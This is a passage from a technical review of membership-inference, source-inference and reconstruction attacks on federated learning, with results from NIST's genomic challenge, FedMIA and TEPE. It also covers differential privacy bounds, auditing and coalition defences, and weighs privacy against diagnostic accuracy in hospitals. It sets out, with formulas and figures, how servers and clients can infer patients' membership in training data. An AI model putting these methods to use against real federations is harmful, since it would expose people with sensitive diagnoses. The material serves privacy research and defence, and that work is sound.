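A second test measured how many members the attack finds when it makes almost no false alarms. It covered only client 4, with 13 members and 103 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.97%. The table shows how many of the 13 members each attack found. The simplified LiRA estimates the losses of non-members from records known to be non-members instead of from shadow models.

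| Training | Combined attack, at most 1 false alarm | Combined attack, at most 3 | Simplified LiRA, at most 1 | Simplified LiRA, at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 6 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member of the unprotected model's training data could be identified with at most three false alarms. At $\varepsilon = 200$ the combined attack still had a true-positive rate of 30.8% with at most one false alarm, but it identified only four plants, and one more or fewer would change the rate by almost eight percentage points. The test also favoured the combined attack, which learned from the true labels of client 4's other records but had no such labels for the other three clients.

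The models in the challenge were easy targets because each client trained for 100 passes on very few plants with a huge number of variants. To measure how differential privacy affects accuracy under more ordinary conditions, de Carvalho Bertoli simulated 50 rounds of federated training with 1, 5 or 20 local passes per round. Without differential privacy, the model reached about 93% accuracy on new plants. At $\varepsilon = 200$ it reached between 80% and 85%. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it failed to learn the task reliably, finishing between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The simulation gave every client a similar mix of plants, and real clients would probably lose more accuracy.

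In these results, the setting that stopped the attack also ruined the model. The organisers reported even weaker protection from differential privacy. In NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), Christine Task of Knexus Research reported that models with $\varepsilon = 10$, $\varepsilon = 200$ and no added noise resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well. The best attack on the most vulnerable client had an 80% success rate. While preparing the challenge, the organisers also found that they could attack models even when the added noise had made the models fail completely at their task.

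The two accounts are hard to reconcile. No entry in de Carvalho Bertoli's table exceeded 27.4% at $\varepsilon = 10$, so the organisers must have measured success differently or counted attacks that the table omits. An average over all clients can also be low even when one client is badly exposed. The formal guarantee does not rule out serious leakage, because $\varepsilon = 10$ allows one plant's record to make a result about 22,000 times as likely. The 24.66% is therefore poor evidence that $\varepsilon = 10$ protects patients.

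The challenge also asked entrants to reconstruct genes, so it is a rare test of both kinds of attack on similar data. Most of a genome is the same in every member of a species, so the organisers picked about 30 highly variable genes that together identify more than 80% of individuals. On the soybean data, attackers recovered fewer than 10% of these genes, with or without differential privacy. The organisers separately gave a second problem, with dog genomes, to Claude and to the research organisation MITRE, and accuracy rose to as much as 40%. Membership inference was much easier than reconstruction in this challenge, although it reveals less.

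### Clients that attack one another

A client can interfere with training as well as query the model. *Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Luan, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes TEPE, an attack that combines the two and needs no prior knowledge of the model or of the other clients' data. The malicious client sends updates designed to spoil the model's predictions, then watches how those predictions change from round to round. If an honest client trains on a record, each round pulls the model's prediction for that record back towards the right answer, so a prediction that resists the poisoning suggests that the record is in the training data.

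TEPE, an attack by Luan and colleagues, is similar to the gradient-ascent attack of Nasr and colleagues but needs only the model's outputs. That would matter mainly in a federation that hides the parameters from its members. Luan and colleagues report that TEPE's accuracy is competitive with most earlier attacks. It evaded two existing defences but not a detection method that they designed for it.

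The idea of an insider attack goes back at least to *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018), in which the parties share predictions instead of model updates. Three parties each train a decision tree on their own data, then average their predicted probabilities for each new case. A customer sees only the average, but a participant can see each party's prediction. The attacking party has a record that one of the other two trained on and must identify which one, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

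The attack's precision was 73% on census records, 68% on handwritten digits, 74% on shopping histories and 82% on CIFAR-10. An outsider who tried to tell members from non-members had a precision of only 55% on the census records and 57% on the digits. The two attackers answer different questions, but a partner may still be able to learn where a record came from when the dataset seems fairly safe from customers.

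Truex and colleagues point out that the parties gain most from working together if their data differ. Three independent models with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% would be right 84.5% of the time by majority vote, while three nearly identical models would gain nothing from voting. But the more two parties' datasets differ, the easier it is to tell from their answers which of them trained on a record. In the experiments, the attack was less accurate when the two targets had similar data.

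Suri and colleagues developed subject-level attacks that need access only to the global model. They tested these attacks on handwritten characters from 3,500 people. Half of the people were members, meaning that the training data included their images, and each member's images were spread evenly over 16 clients. The attacker had samples of each person's handwriting that were not in the training data, and knew which of 100 of these people were members.

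With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack correctly classified 82% of people. It found 89% of the members, and 79% of the people it flagged were members. It still worked well when the attacker knew the membership of only five people instead of 100. Observing the model over all the rounds was hardly better than querying the final version. The federated model exposed people about as much as a model trained on pooled data, and considerably more than models that each client trained separately.

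Unlike a real federation, this one spread each member's roughly 70 training images across all 16 clients, so each client held about four images of every member. Any client would already know who the members were. The experiment shows what the server or an outsider could learn, but not what one hospital could learn about patients it has never treated.

The attack failed completely on a second dataset, the lines spoken by characters in Shakespeare's plays. The model predicted the next letter, and its loss was almost the same on the lines of characters it had trained on as on the lines of other characters. Suri and colleagues think this is because all the characters use the alphabet in much the same way.

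They also repeated the handwriting experiment with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 4$, applied to records, people or clients.

| What differential privacy protected | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 91.9% |
| Each record | 73% | 85.1% |
| Each person | 65% | 81.5% |
| Each client | 51% | 41.0% |

Protecting each record was the least effective defence against this attack, because one person has many records. Protecting each client stopped the attack but left the model with an accuracy below 50%. Protecting each person lowered accuracy by about ten points and left the attacker with a modest advantage. These models had far more data per client than the soybean models, which probably explains why they could learn at a much lower $\varepsilon$.

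Another attack tries to identify which client held a record. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) tested it in federations of 3 to 10 clients that trained graph neural networks, which are models for data whose records are linked to one another, and reports that it beat guessing by at least 95%. With ten clients, a guess is right one time in ten, so a 95% improvement would mean naming the right client only about a fifth of the time.

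### A server that sees every update

A server that receives the clients' updates separately can compare the clients. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* responded to an earlier attack that could tell whether a profile of someone's movements was in a federation's training data, but not which client had it. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, the smallest-loss rule described earlier picks out the right client more often than guessing would whenever a client's model behaves differently on its own training data than the other clients' models do.

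*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed this comparison into a much stronger attack. It works like offline LiRA but uses the other clients' models in place of shadow models. This is possible if each record belongs to only one client, because the other clients' models were then not trained on it.

In each round, the server computes the gradient of the loss on the record and measures how closely each client's update resembles it. The update of a client that trained on the record should resemble it more. The server fits a bell curve to the values from the other clients and finds how much of the curve lies below the value from the client under attack. It then averages the result over all $T$ rounds:

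$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\left(\frac{m_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the value for the client under attack, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation for the other clients, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Suppose that in one round, the updates of nine other hospitals have an average similarity of 0.02 to the gradient on Ana's scan, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Hospital A's update has a similarity of 0.04, which is two standard deviations above the mean, so the round scores 0.98. Over many rounds, a hospital that never trained on her scan should average about 0.5. The server can also use the loss instead of the gradient similarity.

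Zhu and colleagues generally used ten clients and 300 rounds. Their server follows the protocol, has no extra data and knows no members in advance. The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The skin photographs come from DermNet, a public collection of skin disease images. ResNet18 and AlexNet are image classifiers.

| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, skin photographs | ResNet18, skin photographs |
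|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.18% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Best earlier attack | 54.7% | 41.0% | 32.2% |
| FedMIA with loss | 53.8% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| FedMIA with gradient similarity | 67.0% | 62.3% | 31.8% |

The attacks in the first and third rows both use the loss. The large difference between their results comes from comparing clients and using every round. At a true-positive rate of 67%, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 670. A 1% prior would rise to 87%, and the 0.1% prior for the city in the HIV example would rise to 40%. In the experiments described so far, no attack that queries a finished model has come close to this rate.

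The attack was much weaker on diffusion models, which generate images, with true-positive rates of 3.0% on CIFAR-100 and 4.5% on another image dataset. In that experiment, the clients shared embeddings (short numerical descriptions that guide image generation) instead of whole models.

Ordinary precautions also removed most of FedMIA's lead over the crudest attack, which uses the loss alone, though some leakage remained. Zhu and colleagues summarise the trade-off between an attack's success and the model's error rate as an area, which is smaller for a more effective attack. When the AlexNet clients added noise to their updates, the area was 0.27 for FedMIA with gradient similarity and 0.35 for the loss alone. When they instead randomly varied their training images and trained on a selection of them, the areas were 0.336 and 0.342.

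Differences between clients made the attack easier. With a very uneven mix of classes, FedMIA's true-positive rate rose above 98%, but an older attack that tracks the loss over the rounds also reached about 95%. Zhu and colleagues note that if a client holds only one class of image, the label may be enough to identify its members. Similarly, if an addiction clinic joined a federation of general hospitals, a patient's diagnosis might identify the clinic as the source of the record without any attack on the model.

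Adding clients strengthened FedMIA, at least in the range of 5 to 30 that Zhu and colleagues tested, because each new client gives the server another model to compare with. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite when a client attacks the averaged model, since each new participant weakens the traces that the others leave in the average. Secure aggregation would block FedMIA, though Zhu and colleagues consider the extra computation and communication it requires an obstacle in practice.

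### The same attack from different positions

These experiments used different models and data, so they do not show how much of the server's success comes from its position. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez (2025) compared the positions directly in *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning*. They gave three clients 10,000 records each and ran the same attack as a server that follows the protocol, a server that cheats, and a client that follows the protocol.

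The attack measures the size of a record's gradient in the last layer once per round. A simple classifier learns from a shadow model how these sizes differ between members and non-members over the rounds. A client can use its own model as the shadow model because it knows which records went into it, while the server has to obtain data resembling the target's and train one. A cheating server isolates its target by averaging the target's updates only with those of the shadow model.

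| Attacker | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, shopping histories |
|---|---|---|
| Server, follows the protocol | 89% | 71% |
| Server, isolates the target | 93% | 72% |
| Client, follows the protocol | 73% | 67% |

An attacker at the server does 16 percentage points better than one at another client on the images, but only four points better on the shopping histories. Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez suggest that the gradients of image networks retain more detail about individual records, and that averaging hides this detail from the other clients. If the same holds for medical data, a federation that trains on scans would benefit more from hiding its updates from the server than one that trains on tables.

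In tests where half of the records were members, the server that followed the protocol found 95% of the members on CIFAR-100 with a precision of 85%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of non-members. If only 1% of the records were members, about one flag in 19 would be correct. FedMIA is a greater threat despite its lower true-positive rate, because it produces far fewer false alarms.

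Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez also found a mistake in the code of an earlier attack, CS-MIA, which tracks the model's confidence in a record from round to round. The code shuffled members and non-members separately between rounds, so each row of the attack's training data mixed scores from several members or several non-members. Such a group is probably easier to classify than a single record. When they rewrote the attack correctly, it did worse than originally published, though about as well as their own.

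The attacks' most alarming result, 90% accuracy at attribute inference, does not show that the model leaked the inferred value. Three clients trained on breast cancer records, and the server inferred whether a tumour's area was large or small when it knew everything else in the record. That included the tumour's radius and perimeter, from which anyone could work out the area without a model. To show a leak, the attack would have to do better on members than on non-members.

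### From simulations to hospitals and phones

Most of these federations had between 3 and 16 clients, and recent work uses similar numbers. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) ran LiRA on satellite and aerial images with 10 and 20 clients. *United We Defend* (2026) tested a defence against seven attacks that follow models over many rounds, including FedMIA and one that uses the slope of the loss. An attacker could plausibly do this in a federation of hospitals, where the same few clients take part in every round.

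None of the experiments described here attacked a working federation or one with as many clients as a phone network. Suri and colleagues grouped the 3,500 writers in the handwriting data into 16 organisations because they were studying clients such as hospitals. Researchers normally treat each writer as a separate client, which could have resembled a network of phones more closely.

The results for servers do not carry over easily to phones. FedMIA averages its evidence over hundreds of rounds, but a phone typically sends only one update, which secure aggregation would hide. Without secure aggregation, a phone's update might reveal more than a hospital's because it comes from one person's small dataset. A single update from the keyboard model is enough to reveal the words the phone's owner has typed.

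The soybean challenge is the closest match to hospitals in size, with roughly 50 to 200 records per client. The smaller Honduran site in the HIV study had 382. But a model has much less opportunity to overfit to a patient record with a few hundred entries than to one with 125,767 gene variants, so the soybean results probably exaggerate the risk to hospitals with such patient records. They are more relevant to hospitals that pool genomes. NIST says that a single hospital system may have only 50 or 100 patients with a given condition, each with millions of variants. The challenge's organisers also asked whether anyone had used federated learning on genomic data to make a discovery that changed clinical practice, and had found nobody by June 2026.

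## What a limit on membership inference guarantees, and what it costs

Membership inference is also worth studying because, by the theorems on reconstruction, a limit on how well attackers can infer membership also limits how well equally well-informed attackers can recover records. Differential privacy is the main defence that provably sets such a limit.

### From the definition to a bound

Consider two training sets that are identical except that one includes Ana's record. A membership attack answers "member" for some of the models that training could produce and "non-member" for the others. Let $S$ be the set of models for which it answers "member". The probability that training with Ana's record produces a model in $S$ is the attack's true-positive rate for her, and the probability that training without it does so is the false-positive rate. The definition of differential privacy compares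 exactly these two probabilities, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), this holds for any record and at every false-positive rate. It also holds against an attacker who can read the parameters and knows all the other records, because the definition covers every pair of adjacent datasets and every set of results. In a federation, the "result" has to include everything the attacker sees, such as the global model from every round.

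The table shows what the bound allows, ignoring $\delta$. The last column shows how far a positive result could raise a prior of 1%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR | 1% prior rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| 5 | Practically no limit | 14.8% | 0.15% | 60% |
| 10 | Practically no limit | Practically no limit | 22% | 99.6% |

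At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker learns very little from a record being flagged as a member. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound is above 100% unless the false-positive rate is below about 0.005%. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it still allows an attack to find 22% of members, ten times as many as LiRA found on an unprotected CIFAR-10 model. The guarantee at $\varepsilon = 10$ therefore does not rule out any of the attacks on that model.

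Salem and colleagues give the tightest known limit on the attacker's advantage, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. When $\delta = 0$, the limit is 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$, so the attacker wins the membership game at most 73% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is 0.9999.

The same reasoning applies to reconstruction. Let $S$ now be the set of models from which an attacker works out Ana's telephone number. If the attacker would guess it with probability $p$ from a model trained without her record, the probability of guessing it from a model trained with her record is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives limits for the three attacks in its title from one general result of this kind.

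For the last four digits of the number, $p$ is 1 in 10,000. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the attacker's chance stays below 3 in 10,000, plus $\delta$, but at $\varepsilon = 10$ the guarantee sets no limit. For a whole random ten-digit number, $\varepsilon = 10$ still limits the chance to about 1 in 450,000, plus $\delta$. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore protect a long secret well and membership hardly at all, because a membership attacker has only two possible answers. Since membership is the hardest thing to hide, a limit on membership inference also protects much other information.

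Salem and colleagues show that differential privacy does not prevent property inference, which is learning a fact about the training data as a whole. A hospital could protect every record this way and still reveal that a third of its patients had been treated for addiction.

### Why passing a test is not a proof

The bound applies to every possible attack, whereas a test covers only the attacks tried. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified almost none of the CIFAR-10 model's training examples, but LiRA identified 8.4% of them, so a hospital that relied on the loss attack would have wrongly declared the model safe.

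A defence can weaken one attack while strengthening another, and a test that uses only the first attack will miss the harm. *United We Defend* evaluates HAMP, which trains a model to be less confident in its answers. When two of ten clients used HAMP, the true-positive rate of one version of the FedMIA attack, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fell from 4.9% to 0.03%, but the other version's rose from 12.4% to 21.1%.

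### One record, one patient or one client

Record-level differential privacy addresses the harm when a single record gives away a diagnosis, but it weakens quickly for patients with many records. If Ana has ten records in the training data, removing them one at a time takes ten steps, and each step can multiply the probability of a result by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Therefore, $\varepsilon = 1$ for each record amounts to $\varepsilon = 10$ for Ana. This fits the handwriting experiment of Suri and colleagues, in which protecting individual records was the weakest defence against an attack on people. Protecting patients rather than records requires the hospitals to know which records belong to the same person, and they may not be allowed to compare records.

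Record-level protection also limits source inference. Moving Ana's record from the addiction clinic to a general hospital means removing one record and adding another, so it changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. In the earlier example of fifty sites, the chance that her record came from the clinic was 2% before any attack. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack on the protected results could raise it above about 13%.

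Client-level differential privacy suits phones, and it would also protect a hospital that wants to hide facts about its patients as a group. But it is much harder to use in a small federation. One of five equal hospitals supplies a fifth of the average, so noise that hides its contribution also drowns out the other four. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026) tried client-level noise with five clients in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, and training diverged. A phone's share of a round with hundreds of participants is small enough to hide with much less noise.

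### Membership tests as audits

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm, and the software that implements it may contain mistakes. Auditors look for them by running a membership attack and rearranging the bound:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.4, so a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for that model would be false. A low true-positive rate proves much less, since a better attack might have achieved a higher one.

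Auditors also have to allow for chance. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes software that repeatedly resamples the test records to put a confidence interval around the estimate. Suppose an attack finds every member and wrongly flags none of 1,000 non-members. The true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%, so the audit establishes only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8. A small hospital with no more test records than this could not show by testing alone that its model's $\varepsilon$ was any higher.

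A client can also use a membership test to measure its own exposure during training. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, designed a test cheap enough to run in every round. It relies on the fact that a model's confidence rises faster on records it is training on. For each record, the client fits a straight line to the model's confidence $c_u$ in rounds $u = 1, \dots, t$ and uses the slope as the score:

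$$b_t = \frac{\sum_u (u-\bar{u})(c_u-\bar{c})}{\sum_u (u-\bar{u})^2}$$

If the confidence in Ana's diagnosis goes from 20% to 40%, 60%, 75% and 90% over five rounds, the slope is 0.175 per round. For a patient whose record the hospital held back, it might go from 20% to 30%, 40%, 45% and 50%, a slope of 0.075. The hospital knows which records it trained on, so it can check how well the slopes separate those records from the ones it held back. If they separate them too well, the hospital can stop before sending its next update.

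Chang and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 among four clients. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack using the slope of the confidence identified 54.4% of the members from the clients' local models, while earlier attacks identified at most 15.2%. Computing the slope took about 1.2 seconds per round, compared with 860 seconds for methods that need a gradient for every record. A version that also trains 16 reference models identified 62.6% of the members but required more computation.

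The models were heavily overfitted, however. The CIFAR-100 model classified all its training images correctly but only 34% of new ones. The table below shows how much overfitting matters on the medical datasets, where every model classified at least 99% of its training records correctly. The attack used only the global models. Guessing would find 2% of members at this false-positive rate.

| Data | Accuracy on new records | TPR at 2% FPR |
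|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 43% | 34.1% |
| Skin disease photographs | 25% | 19.0% |
| Retinal scans | 82% | 6.4% |
| Pneumonia images | 91% | 4.8% |
| Kidney CT scans | 96% | 2.4% |

The attack barely beat guessing on the kidney scans. On CIFAR-10, it kept improving after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so a federation that stops training at that point loses little accuracy and reveals less about who was in the training data.

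Chang and colleagues also found that risk varied more among clients when they held different mixes of classes. *PQFed* (2025), however, reports nearly the same risk for all clients on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, especially at $\varepsilon = 10$ or below. A federation of similar hospitals might therefore be able to rely on the average risk across its clients, but one that includes an addiction clinic should let the clinic run its own test.

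Developers can estimate a model's exposure with little compute using Dodd and colleagues' method, which compares the model's losses on its training data with its losses on held-out data. For image classifiers, the share of non-members that the loss attack can confidently recognise predicts LiRA's true-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. This works because the most exposed members are hard or unusual records, on which the model would have a high loss if it had not trained on them. The shortage of high-loss records in the training data, relative to the held-out data, therefore shows roughly how many such members there are. The error is large compared with LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% on CIFAR-10, so the method is better for comparing models than for certifying one.

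The most recent audit for federated learning checks the clients' behaviour instead of the model. In Kuehne-Schlinkert's scheme, the server sends clients a small test batch each round, which they cannot predict. Every client computes the gradient on the batch and returns a short fingerprint of the result. A client that has altered its copy of the model to run an active attack returns the wrong fingerprint. In federations of up to 50 clients, the scheme detected two such attacks every time, with no false alarms. Honest clients' fingerprints differed by at most 3.2%, because their computers round numbers differently, while one of the attacks changed 89% of the fingerprint.

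This audit fails against an attacker who only observes. It also fails against one who answers the server's queries with an untouched copy of the model, which any competent attacker could keep. It also assumes an honest server, although a curious server can mount the strongest attacks known.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation blocks attacks that compare one client's update with another's, such as FedMIA and the usual form of source inference. In *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025), the hospitals also leave a mask on the sum, so the server never sees the global model. The hospitals remove the mask when they get the model back.

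*Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that its protocol remains vulnerable to membership inference because clients still receive the global model. Preventing this would mean training on encrypted models, which the paper predicts would be very slow for large neural networks.

Experiments by Chang and colleagues indicate how much risk remains. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 12.8% of CIFAR-100 members from the local models, which secure aggregation would hide, and 15.2% from the global models, which it would leave visible. They suspect that the global models leaked at least as much because their confidence fluctuates less from round to round. There were also only four clients, so averaging could do little to dilute any one client's data. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with small clients, increasing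 their number from 10 to 100 cut the attack's true-positive rate from 52% to 23%, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

The protection also depends on the server following the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can bypass it no matter how many clients take part.

### Clients that defend themselves together

*United We Defend* proposes a defence for a coalition of clients that trust one another, such as hospitals under the same management. The defence limits how often the model trains on each record. In every round, each member trains on only some of the classes, chosen so that together the members cover all of them. On CIFAR-100, each member starts with 50 of the 100 classes and ends with 20. After ten rounds, members also bring back some of the records they left out, choosing those that help accuracy most,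 and train the model not to become too confident about them. Finally, members add noise to the last part of their updates, and this noise cancels out when the server averages the updates.

The table gives the true-positive rates of seven attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when five of ten clients used each defence. The means are recalculated from the individual results because some published averages do not match them. DP-SGD is the standard way to train with differential privacy.

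| Defence | Mean of seven attacks | Most successful attack | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 12.4% | (46% accurate) |
| Noise added to updates | 7.2% | 12.5% | −18 points |
| DP-SGD | 5.7% | 16.9% | −5 points |
| HAMP | 8.5% | 15.0% | −10 points |
| Coalition | 1.7% | 4.2% | −3 points |

When all ten clients took part, the coalition defence lowered accuracy by four points, compared with 16 for DP-SGD. In this setting, SeqMIA, an attack that follows the model over many rounds, identified 0.6% of members under the coalition defence and 47% under DP-SGD.

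These results are good, but no theorem supports them. An attacker who knows which clients are in the coalition can average their models, which cancels the noise. In one such attack on a coalition of two, the true-positive rate rose from 1.5% without the defence to 5.5% with it, although the attack's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.56. The defence also depends on every member of the coalition being honest. It needs data with class labels, so it would not work directly for a language model trained on doctors' letters.

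### Who pays for protection

Jebreel and colleagues think most of this protection is unnecessary. They regard membership inference as a weak threat under realistic conditions, so they argue that using it to measure privacy exaggerates the risk and leads developers to add noise that makes models worse. They warn that in healthcare even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly in diagnosing rare diseases.

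Noise reduces accuracy, and the soybean models in the NIST challenge became useless at $\varepsilon = 10$. On the Texas hospital records, Kuehne-Schlinkert found that differential privacy either lowered accuracy moderately and left some leakage, or removed the leakage and lowered accuracy by about thirty percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the model was 42% accurate and the attack's AUC was 0.55, close to guessing. The formal bound at that setting allows far more leakage than the attack achieved, so a developer who cares only about known attacks can often use less noise than one who wants a meaningful guarantee.

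Jebreel and colleagues advise developers to check first whether the training data could reveal anything confidential and, if not, to add no protection. If it could, they suggest preventing overfitting and changing the data that creates the risk. Their methods for changing the data are sampling, varying the confidential values among similar records (a standard called *l*-diversity), and replacing unusual values with artificial ones (partial synthesis).

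Avoiding overfitting is sensible whether or not the other measures are. Changing the data is less suited to the cases where membership matters most. An HIV clinic, for example, could vary HIV status in its data only by adding patients without HIV. Partial synthesis could protect a patient with a rare combination of findings, but the doctors may want the model to learn that combination.

A simple count supports the critics. If a diagnostic model serves 100,000 patients, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong diagnoses. LiRA identified only about 20 of the 25,000 members of the best-trained CIFAR-10 model's training set. Few people would accept 1,000 wrong diagnoses to keep 20 memberships secret, if those were the only considerations.

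But the two losses fall on different people. The extra errors are spread over everyone who will use the model, and a doctor may catch some of them. The exposure falls on a few of the people who supplied the data, and according to Dodd and colleagues, they tend to be those with unusual records. A stranger's better diagnosis does not compensate a woman whose employer learns that she has HIV, and an average over all patients conceals her loss. She may also have agreed to let her data be used on the understanding that her diagnosis would stay private.

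For rare diseases, though, the patients who most need protection may belong to the same group that loses the most accuracy. Because differential privacy limits each record's influence, a model trained with it learns little about a condition that only a handful of patients have. Those patients are the most exposed to membership inference if no noise is added, but adding noise is likely to make the model least accurate for others with the same disease. To decide what is best for this group, a hospital would have to measure accuracy and attack success within it, since averages over all patients could hide both effects. It would have very few patients on whom to measure them.
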